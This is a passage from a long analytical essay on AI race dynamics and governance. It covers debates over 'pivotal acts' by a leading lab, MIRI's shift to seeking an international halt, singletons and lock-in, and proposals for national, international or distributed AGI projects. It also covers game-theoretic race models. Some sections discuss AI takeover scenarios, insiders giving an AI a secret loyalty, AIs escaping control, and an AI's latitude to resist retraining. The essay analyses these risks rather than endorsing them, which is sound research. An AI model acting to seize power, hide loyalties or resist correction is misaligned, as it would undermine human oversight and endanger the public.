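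Wentworth's more basic complaint was that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems of getting the major governments to act together. Wentworth guessed that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react. Commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point about MIRI's older plan, though he described his comment as one-quarter devil's advocacy. As he understood it, the pitch for building a friendly AI was that the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse, so a list of its faults could not refute the pitch. He thought an international project would have many of the same faults, including hidden safety problems and senior staff in a position to seize power.

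Wentworth and Byrnes are right that the plans need comparing. But Wentworth gave no calculation for his estimate, and another reader gave a strong reason to doubt it. Governments would treat a laboratory that destroyed the world's chips as an enemy and build more chips. The laboratory would have to defeat every army and more or less become the world's government, or persuade the existing governments to go along. An AI that could do this safely might be almost as hard to build as the complete friendly AI that the limited plan was supposed to avoid. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be pivotal, and suggested that some other act might not anger governments at all. Until someone describes one that would work, there is little basis for saying that acting alone is far easier.

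Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the intentions that lead up to it. Nobody can carry out a pivotal act without first building an organisation willing to do so, and that organisation frightens others for as long as it exists. Wentworth said he had allowed for this and still thought the comparison favoured his view. They still disagree about how strongly others would react. A unilateral plan might still have the better odds if rivals merely become unfriendly, but if they rush out an unsafe AI first, the laboratory never gets to act.

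Another commenter thought the laboratory's intentions would hardly matter, because an aligned AI (one that shares its makers' goals) would persuade them to make the right choice about whether to carry out a pivotal act. Since everyone could foresee this, he didn't expect the plan to affect the race. But this would reassure rivals only if they already trusted an AI built by people they feared.

### Talking about the option without planning it

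Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, was happy to add pivotal processes to the discussion but objected to making pivotal acts disreputable. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that renouncing drastic action makes a project "safer" in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make a disaster more likely overall. He compared this to American regulators blocking Covid tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone but led to much more harm from the lack of testing. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless something pivotal happened first. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so extra committees or partners could take time they didn't have. And he worried that flaws would be harder to spot in plans with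 many steps and actors.

Bensinger's argument for open discussion doesn't depend on all of that pessimism. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that someone would have to carry out a pivotal act, treating the idea as shameful would leave that person to improvise when they could have drawn on decades of open debate. Bensinger put the chance that a pivotal process would save the world, if anything did, at about 2 to 5 per cent. The commenter he was arguing with gave roughly the same odds to a planned pivotal act. Bensinger proposed that both sides encourage people to take both options seriously.

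The commenter thought the opposite harm was already happening. In his experience, the idea of a pivotal act made people look for sudden, decisive moves and ignore small changes that might add up, such as persuading another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He said people on LessWrong tended to dismiss gentler proposals as unworkable. This is a version of the complaint that talk of friendly AI projects crowds out alternatives, and it is based on one participant's impression.

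Critch's argument is mainly about laboratories that intend to build AI first and stop everyone else, and shaming people who discuss this wouldn't change what those laboratories intend. It might even encourage a laboratory to hide its intention, which would alarm rivals more when a former employee told them. But outsiders can't easily separate analysis from planning when the same people do both. A historian's essay on whether someone might need to stop all AI projects would probably frighten nobody, but MIRI published such analysis after years of saying it might build the AI itself.

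### Why outsiders resist people who want to help

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo extended the worry from laboratories with drastic plans to the whole AI safety community. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, and keep research and models from being released. They also recruit students and favour people who share their concerns for jobs and grants. Ngo accepted that getting anything done requires some of this, but thought AI safety did more of it than most advocacy movements because its members focus on consequences, feel unusual urgency and responsibility,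 and concentrate on elites.

Ngo expected resistance because outsiders can't see motives. People who want power often give good reasons for it, so a sensible observer discounts the reasons and looks at who would end up with more power. His examples of resistance were criticism of billionaire funding and of companies that withheld their models, journalism that portrayed AI safety as a conspiracy, disputes over whose values AI would follow, and a movement to accelerate AI that had formed around open-source models. He thought the struggles for power would get harder as more people realised how much power AI could give them, since some of them would be very good at winning.

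Ngo recommended work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to keep power from becoming concentrated. He also advised caring less about whether decision-makers already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent under stress, because the dangers would become obvious to more people over time. In a later addition, he warned against believing that it is your job to "ensure" a good outcome. People who believe this try to control others who might spoil the plan, and the resistance they meet makes them more worried and so more controlling. The friendly AI project is a clear case of this mindset, although Ngo's warning was much broader.

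Several readers objected to hearing this from an employee of OpenAI. They said the company was seeking far more power than any safety group, and that its critics were partly trying to restrain it. Ngo answered that the public already expects companies to seek power. Another reader asked how he knew that AI safety was more power-seeking than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo said he had only claimed it was more power-seeking than "most" advocacy groups, and wasn't sure even of that.

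The more important objection is that the backlash would have happened anyway, because people who want AI to advance as fast as possible will oppose anyone who wants to slow it down, however humbly they ask. Ngo replied that disagreement is different from organised opposition. In his account, attacks on open-source AI helped turn scattered anonymous online posters into a political force. He had also met principled libertarians who moved toward the same side because they opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. His account describes real events, but it rests on his own observations. It also concerns a reaction to proposed restrictions, so it is little evidence of whether different language would have softened that reaction.

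A reviewer who later revisited the post thought Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid. In the reviewer's view, American politics will polarise almost any prominent issue unless the electoral system changes, so campaigners have to choose between making AI prominent enough to pass laws and keeping it uncontroversial. If the reviewer is right, cooperative behaviour will prevent less of the backlash than Ngo hoped.

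MIRI's defenders said in the same discussion that its aims fell well short of taking over the world, and that it had mostly described what someone with a powerful AI ought to do. Ngo thought this would make little difference to outsiders, because it is hard to prove that you want power for good reasons. But he added that MIRI's version had been too strange to provoke much resistance, beyond accusations that it was a cult. Ngo's account counts against the claim that MIRI's early talk frightened powerful rivals into racing, and fits Hanson's condition that an announced plan alarms only those who think it might succeed.

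### From building first to asking everyone to stop

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, describes in a strategy update how often the organisation has changed course (MIRI, 2024). It first aimed, in 2000, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had decided that this was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to making AI safe. It built communities interested in the problem, concentrated on mathematical theory from 2013, and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. At the end of 2020, its leaders judged that the programme had "largely failed".

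In 2023 MIRI's main objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it from malicious or careless users. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, said the aim was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, reported that Bensinger, who had defended discussion of pivotal acts two years earlier, was now arguing that the American government should lead an alliance to halt the development of superintelligence rather than race to build it.

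MIRI changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. The Senate majority leader, for example, opened a 2023 forum by asking participants how likely they thought doom was. MIRI still considered policy very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. Critch had predicted something like this when he said that surprising AI systems would bring in outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. But those systems came from the companies racing to build AI, so this only partly supports the cooperative approach.

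Neither of MIRI's reasons is that the old plan was provocative or wrong in principle. Wei Dai wants critics to stop relying only on the technical difficulty of safety, since many of his other objections to the plan also apply to those now in the race. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that the plan would have been bad even if safety had turned out to be easy. A small group would have had the power to alter or destroy the world without most people's trust, and its AI would have depended on philosophical positions that are still controversial.

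An international halt meets much of Critch's objection, because nobody gains an AI that could overpower everyone else. But enforcing it still takes a great deal of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed, and would supervise training above 10²² operations. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the rules.

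Each leading power could check the other's compliance for itself, but the two would be the only initial members of the council governing the agreement. They would offer other countries security and access to AI, put pressure on those that held out, perhaps through sanctions, and if necessary suppress AI development elsewhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Ngo described MIRI's current policies as strongly centralising, and by his reasoning they should provoke resistance too.

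One MIRI sympathiser calls the proposed ban a pivotal act. It is closer to what Critch meant by a pivotal process if many states negotiate it and carry it out, but the difference becomes small if two governments impose it on everyone else. Yudkowsky asked Critch who would do the monitoring and what would happen to countries that refused, and those questions now apply to his own organisation's policy. The draft agreement covers monitoring in some detail but refusal only in outline. A government that distrusted the coalition could at least read the terms before deciding whether to join, an opportunity that a rival could not expect from a laboratory waiting until it was strong enough to act.

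## One controller of the future or many

Two governments that could stop AI development anywhere in the world would hold much of the power that Bostrom attributed to a singleton, even if they never built a superintelligence. Whether that is worrying depends on what a singleton would be like, and people in this debate have imagined very different kinds.

### The case for a single highest authority

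Bostrom thought a singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants could elect the representatives who ran it. If a superintelligent machine were in charge, it might do little more than guarantee security in the background, and people might hardly notice it. Any singleton could solve coordination problems for the whole world. Independent states may be unable to stop an arms race that all of them would rather avoid, or to stop one state from gaining a decisive strategic advantage and taking everything. Bostrom thought a singleton created before that happened might share the benefits of technology more fairly than the one that would form afterwards. He guessed that life from Earth would more likely than not end up in a singleton of some kind.

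Yudkowsky argued for the same conclusion more vehemently in "Singletons Rule OK", his 2008 post against Hanson. He pictured a future with many powers, each physically able to attack any other. They would spend huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence and race to seize unclaimed stars, mostly so they could seize more. The idea of that race came from Hanson, whose 1998 model predicted that competing colonists would burn up the resources of space if nobody coordinated them.

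Yudkowsky also argued that a future that reliably prevents slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people from doing certain things with their computing power. He imagined a sadistic murderer who owned a star-powered computer, filled it with captive minds and could fight off any rescuer.

A commenter thought the neighbours could handle the murderer by pointing a hundred enormous lasers at him. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing in there. The commenter answered that a healthy society could demand an account of how people used its resources. Carl Shulman pointed out that a shared moral code with a means of enforcement would itself be a singleton on Bostrom's definition. The commenter replied that we must already be living in one, and that nobody minds. Much of this disagreement was about the word "singleton". Yudkowsky wanted certain rules to hold everywhere, but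 he did not insist on a single ruler either. If AI improved too slowly for any one system to take over, he would have settled for uploads writing a constitution under majority control.

Hanson agreed that we might want a singleton if we could choose which sort we got, but he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. Bostrom also saw danger in one nation trying to impose a singleton on strong opponents, though he added that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. This makes the subject awkward to discuss, because people can create a singleton by consent only if they talk about it openly, probably for years, and a government listening can't easily tell whether the speakers would be willing to create one without consent.

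### When a mistake becomes permanent

Lock-in is the possibility that one group's errors or values become permanent. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign ideas get in, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Bostrom noted that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it. If surveillance and mind control let it catch every internal challenge, it might last forever. He suggested that a good singleton could guard against its own failure by deliberately preserving different societies within it.

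One reader of "Singletons Rule OK" said that any government with absolute power terrified him because, however wise its founders were, a tyrant would eventually take control and freedom would have little hope of returning. He preferred "contending powers and lots of incidental casualties". Yudkowsky answered that power corrupts humans but would not corrupt a properly designed AI, although he admitted that trusting the humans who set it up was "not simple". His answer covers only lock-in through corruption. A sincere government of 1800 with an incorruptible machine could also have made some terrible practices permanent.

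Shulman argued that this worry counts in favour of a singleton. If we are unsure what is right, we should favour arrangements that we can undo, and a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonists. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described a nearer example of how competition could lock in an outcome. Owners of digital workers would have a strong incentive to keep copying them until one more copy earned only the cost of its electricity and hardware. The workers might suffer terribly, and no single government could prevent it, because a country that protected their welfare would lose the business to one that didn't.

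Shulman's point holds only if the people or machines running the singleton are willing to dissolve it. Still, a world of many powers can't necessarily correct its mistakes either, and critics of friendly AI projects who assume that it can are ignoring part of the problem.

### Whose orders the AI follows

Before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, some researchers had begun using the term "AI control problem" where others would have written "friendly AI". Wei Dai objected in an online exchange that an AI under a person's perfect control could still be extremely dangerous, because most people aren't very altruistic or rational. He also disliked the term because it reminded people of engineering problems such as aircraft flight control, and so could lead them to think that researchers could make AI safe through a series of small improvements. He believed the main difficulty was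 philosophical, and that people who thought of it as engineering would overestimate how much extra money and staff could help.

The researcher Wei Dai was answering found the phrase convenient because it separated the problems AI raises from an older one, that humanity doesn't know what it wants to do with its society in the long run. The researcher thought "friendliness" sounded silly. He also used "safe", but people can make an AI safe just by limiting what it can do, so the word leaves out the hope of benefiting from it. Someone else in the exchange replied that not knowing what we want is tolerable only until some change threatens to lock in one answer. That seems right, and it is why Wei Dai's complaint was about more than wording.

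Bostrom later called the two halves of this difficulty the control problem (how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) and the political problem (how to get the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good). Solving the first can make the second worse, because people have more reason to compete for control of an AI that obeys.

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain who would hold that right by default. The project's governing board would have the last word on the AI's rules, including later changes. In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. In their view, a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that AGI soon leads to superintelligence, could turn the project into a de facto world government without anyone having planned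 one. A rival who expects this would be alarmed to hear that somebody had solved the control problem.

People have less to fight over if success means an AI that acts for everyone. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the fullest proposal of this kind. But someone still has to choose the procedure, and his starts from the wishes of existing humans, which gives future people, animals and digital minds no direct say. Builders with good motives could also get the goal wrong. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

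Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried something in between. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes its passage on power. Claude should not help anyone gain or concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison is apt because people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI that did those jobs obediently would remove that obstacle.

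If Claude reliably refused to help with a coup, controlling Anthropic would give someone less power. But Anthropic wrote the rule and could train another model without it. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that the language of constitutions and virtue may obscure who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour and who answers for it. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, "Claude's new constitution", also says that when aims conflict Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. So Claude may decline an order to help with a coup, but it has less room to resist people who retrain it to comply. There are good safety reasons for that, since a model with flawed values might also think it was resisting tyrants. A rival government, though, has no way to verify the intent stated in the published rule, and it may not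 share Anthropic's view of which uses of power are legitimate.

### One national project

Many of the same fears come up in arguments over who should build the AI. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if the United States merged the leading Western efforts into one.

The merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation might have slowed the companies without a merger. Pooling the companies' chips might speed up American development at first, but if it gave the United States a longer lead over China, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to interrupt the supply of chips. The American project would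 probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing projects. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether racing between the two countries would increase or decrease.

They also argue that if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead, because the story about the race would be stronger. This prediction is plausible, though they offer no case of it happening. If it is right, race framing could waste the extra time that people had used it to gain.

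The effect on security is just as hard to predict. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more government help defending them, but it is a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences are ready.

Concentration of power is the deciding issue for Hadshar and Davidson. A single project would have no commercial reason to sell its best AI, so the people running it could keep that AI to themselves and leave everyone else with something weaker. It would also work closely with the White House. An insider could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, making it covertly serve one person, because fewer outside experts would be able to notice. All of this would make a coup more likely. Congress could require the project to let private companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But a government can abandon these rules, and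 Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Private companies have a more lasting reason to share what they make, because they must compete to survive.

Their best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance, but they stress that they are very unsure. Much depends on how dangerous one thinks AI itself is, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AIs, so each additional project is another draw. Another reader thought centralising would slow progress massively. Anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would give both arguments more weight than the risk of a coup, provided the single project did go slowly.

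Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralisation is inevitable. Two projects can both cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, American law discourages monopolies, and a government can involve itself through defence contracts without owning anything. Some people think centralisation is coming anyway and so want to set up a good version early, but this belief could be self-fulfilling. Officials who think a merger is inevitable will start preparing one, and foreign officials who notice the preparations will start on their own. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes the American merger as a scenario and identifies seven features that would make it less dangerous. This is useful if the merger happens, and one can plan for something without recommending it, but foreign officials might read the paper as a recommendation.

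A single national project seems like the obvious choice to people who see AI development as a race against one enemy to one finish line, because they see competition at home as wasted effort. The choice seems much less obvious once they start to worry about their own government.

### A project shared between governments

MacAskill prefers a project that several governments oversee. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his version, which he offers tentatively as work in progress. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could object. Each member would also fear losing its power to the rest, so all would have reason to demand checks and balances from the start.

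His model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Choosing the AI's basic goals, deploying it, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

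Members would stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Members would encrypt the weights and divide them so that no government could steal the AI. These arrangements would make it hard for the United States to impose its goals on the system, but it could still veto everyone else's, since no major decision could get two-thirds of the vote without it.

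This project is less likely than an American one to let one country's leader become dictator of the world. It may do less for countries outside it. MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept that. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, some of the equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the prospect of a world government makes excluded countries more likely to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack. A United Nations project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks it is less feasible and worries about concessions to authoritarian states.

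One of their arguments for leaving those states out is that a coalition of democracies captures most of the gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, while including all of humanity adds only one or two more. That may be right, but those last one or two orders of magnitude include most of the world's population, and some of the excluded governments have nuclear weapons.

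MacAskill and Hadshar would deal with lock-in by making the arrangement temporary. The draft treaty requires members to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. They hope people will design something better after more thought and with AI's help. This is sensible, but by then the project might be too powerful for anyone to threaten, and the expiry date will only work if members can enforce it, so the kill switches and divided weights may matter more than the date.

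The plan also depends on what leaders believe. MacAskill suggests making them more aware that an intelligence explosion could be near, because they would then accept arrangements that now seem far-fetched. He also lists ways other countries might press the United States to share control, including cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war. He expects such threats to become more plausible as leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion. Warning leaders could therefore make both negotiation and conflict more likely, and he does not estimate which would happen first.

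### When there is enough to share

Outsiders would find promises easier to believe if the people making them had little to lose by keeping them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks very advanced AI could bring this about. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) begins with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. He then supposes the stock grows a thousandfold. Each actor could become hundreds of times richer, and getting a substantial share at all matters much more than getting 90 per cent instead of half.

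Suppose two sides each start with half of the original stock of resources and value resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same. If the total grows by half and they split it evenly, each gains ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A side that took 90 per cent would gain ln 2.7, or 0.99. Trying for 90 per cent is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failing and ending up back at the starting point is below about 59 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split is worth ln 1,000, or 6.91, and taking 90 per cent is worth ln 1,800, or 7.50, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 8 per cent. The acceptable risk would be lower still if failure could mean a war that destroyed both sides.

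In this calculation, the extra value of the larger share is 0.59 in both cases, but each side could now lose more by fighting for it. Drexler notes this limit of the logarithmic model and adds that most people earning $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. He also says that decision-makers must see the whole expansion as a single choice. If it came in small steps, each step would look like the old contest over modest gains.

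Drexler's argument is about resources, and he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He says that a country could be secure even if its neighbour became far richer, but leaves the demonstration for elsewhere. Much of the race framing depends on doubting this claim. A government that fears conquest won't feel safe just because the conqueror would have plenty to share. The argument also doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's indifferent AI, which values each additional star as much as the last.

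It does suggest describing AI as a source of coming abundance. The incentives change only if leaders understand this prospect beforehand, so describing AI this way could make cooperation more likely, just as describing it as a decisive weapon could make conflict more likely. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends that the United States find ways to commit itself to sharing benefits and respecting sovereignty, so that other countries feel less need to race. In the newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler has since argued that radical uncertainty about AI and its military uses favours cooperative stability over a bet on winning. He wants governments to use strategic pressure, not just goodwill, to overcome the obstacles to deals that benefit both sides.

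### Several companies

Current defenders of distributed development usually want several companies under firm regulation, the arrangement that spreads abundance to other people most directly. Companies that compete for customers have to offer good AI at low prices, which keeps the rest of the world closer to the frontier. They also have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. Hadshar and Davidson think competition may even encourage safety, if companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals or if customers can tell which systems are safer. Although customers can probably tell whether a chatbot insults them, they cannot tell whether an AI has a hidden loyalty or would try to escape control, which are the dangers in dispute.

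The obvious drawback of having many developers is racing, and one company may still pull far enough ahead to dominate. Hadshar and Davidson think regulators could make that risk very low. They could require the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best models. To limit its lead, they could also require it to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. And a central body could require companies to seek approval before training a much more capable system. All of these measures require a state strong enough to impose them on the most powerful companies in the world, so this kind of distributed development still relies on central authority, held by the regulator instead of a laboratory.

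Mixed arrangements are also possible. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies to adapt and sell. Or companies could stay private but open their ownership to people, pension funds and governments everywhere. A purely national project in the United States would give no formal say to the roughly 96 per cent of people who live elsewhere, whereas anyone with savings could buy shares in a company. Rich people would have far more influence than poor ones. But rivals who owned part of the leading company would have something to lose by attacking it, and property law has been tested for longer than any constitution for AGI.

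People with almost the same fears about AGI can disagree about whether to centralise its development, as researchers at Forethought do. In 2024 Hadshar and Davidson judged that a single Western project would concentrate too much power. In 2026 MacAskill tentatively preferred an international project with at least a short monopoly on AGI, because a monopolist can slow down. His main hesitations were that such a project would be very unusual, that bureaucracy might lead to worse decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. The two positions are compatible, since a coalition could restrain its members in ways that a single government would not restrain itself.

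The same AI systems can fairly be described as an industry or as a weapon. If people think of AI as an industry, with products, customers and monopolists, competing companies seem natural and a government takeover seems extreme, but leaving AI to companies sounds reckless if they think of it as a weapon.

### Releasing everything

Open release goes further, because developers publish the code and methods for anyone to use. Fear of an "AGI dictatorship" helped motivate OpenAI's founders. One of them, Elon Musk, said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom examined this idea at length. He favoured openness in the short term but took a mostly unfavourable view of it for the final stages of development.

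If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the race gets closer. A leader then can't stop to make its AI safe. If building and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the system is finished, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. The same is true if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

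In return, openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. But if computing power is already plentiful and progress depends on one last insight, anybody might supply it, including a small group. In a closed world, a large organisation has a more than proportional advantage because each developer must make every discovery itself. When everyone works from shared knowledge, a group a tenth the size might have roughly a tenth of the chance, and a few people could succeed by luck.

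Bostrom also distinguishes capture by a small group from the formation of a singleton. Openness makes both less likely, but someone could oppose capture and still want a singleton, for instance one in which many people's wishes count. His main reason for wanting one is that some future technology may make attack much cheaper than defence. If engineering a devastating microorganism became cheap while protecting against it stayed expensive, somebody in a world with many independent powers would eventually release one, perhaps by accident.

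Musk hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom replied that competition among many humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet with us. AIs built from the same published code may also share a flaw, so openness could produce more systems with less variety among them.

Openness could still reassure rivals if it worked as a promise to share the benefits. Developers who expect to benefit even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. But Bostrom saw that a project can't credibly make this promise while planning to stop publishing when its AI becomes dangerous, and he thought safety might require stopping then. He was more willing to recommend openness about safety methods, goals and plans, and he suggested that developers own shares in each other. None of this requires publishing the code. If rivals believed what they were told,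 they would know what the winner intended, which matters most to them.

People who think of AI as knowledge, or as a power every citizen should have, tend to see open release as the obvious choice. The comparison with knowledge is good for most present systems, but poor for systems that would let a single user do irreparable harm.

### How close the developers are

In late 2026 no public developer is far ahead. Artificial Analysis put a Google model at the top of its index when only selected users had access to it ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026). Three weeks later, it ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ("Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon", November 2026). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and trail by some months. China also has less hardware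 with which to catch up. Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest ("What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", November 2026).

These comparisons leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released. A company could be further ahead than it appears, and its competitors would have to guess by how much.

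AI that does AI research could widen the gap between a leading company and its followers. OpenAI (November 2026), in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose two companies are a month apart and automation makes research ten times faster. The follower may still reach each milestone a month late, but by then the leader will have made as much progress as used to take ten months. If the leader also keeps its best research AI to itself, the follower's delay will grow too.

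Several things could prevent this. Experiments still need chips, and the tasks that AI does badly will hold back the ones it does well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Every leading company is automating its research, so no one company gets all of the benefit. MacAskill and Hadshar say the leader's power would depend on how fast AI improves, how long that lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. They think nobody can yet rule out the extreme case on any of the three.

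The size of the gap also determines how cautious a developer can be without losing its lead. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal that the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds and use the time to negotiate treaties with other countries. A company that paused alone for a month could fall behind a domestic rival. If the government made every American company pause, the main competitor would be China, and a lead of several months would probably survive. It might not survive the six months in Bostrom's example. A developer that had automated its research might be able to stop for that long, but it would also be much closer to a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether it would use its lead to pause or to seize that advantage.

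## What formal models of AI races say about beliefs and hostility

When a rival must act before it knows a leader's intentions, game theory can help work out the consequences of different guesses about them. A modeller writes down what each side wants, knows and can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own choice. Hostility and expectations affect the outcome in most models of AI races, though not always in the way that critics of race talk suppose.

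### How much care a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a number µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team that is 0.1 behind in capability can therefore catch up by accepting ten percentage points more risk.

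A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly Hanson's total war. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

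Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower accepts defeat, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d, and it can then expect a payoff of about s − d. It will stay behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. So the leader can afford safety of d/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it is any more careful than that, the follower will overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

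| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it stays behind or overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enters this calculation. A leader has reason to take extra risks when its follower fears it, but not when it merely hates its follower. Any harm from talk here would come from making the follower dread the leader's victory, as announcing a planned takeover might. A believable promise to share the benefits would have the opposite effect.

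The paper also works out the average risk when capabilities are random. For µ = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

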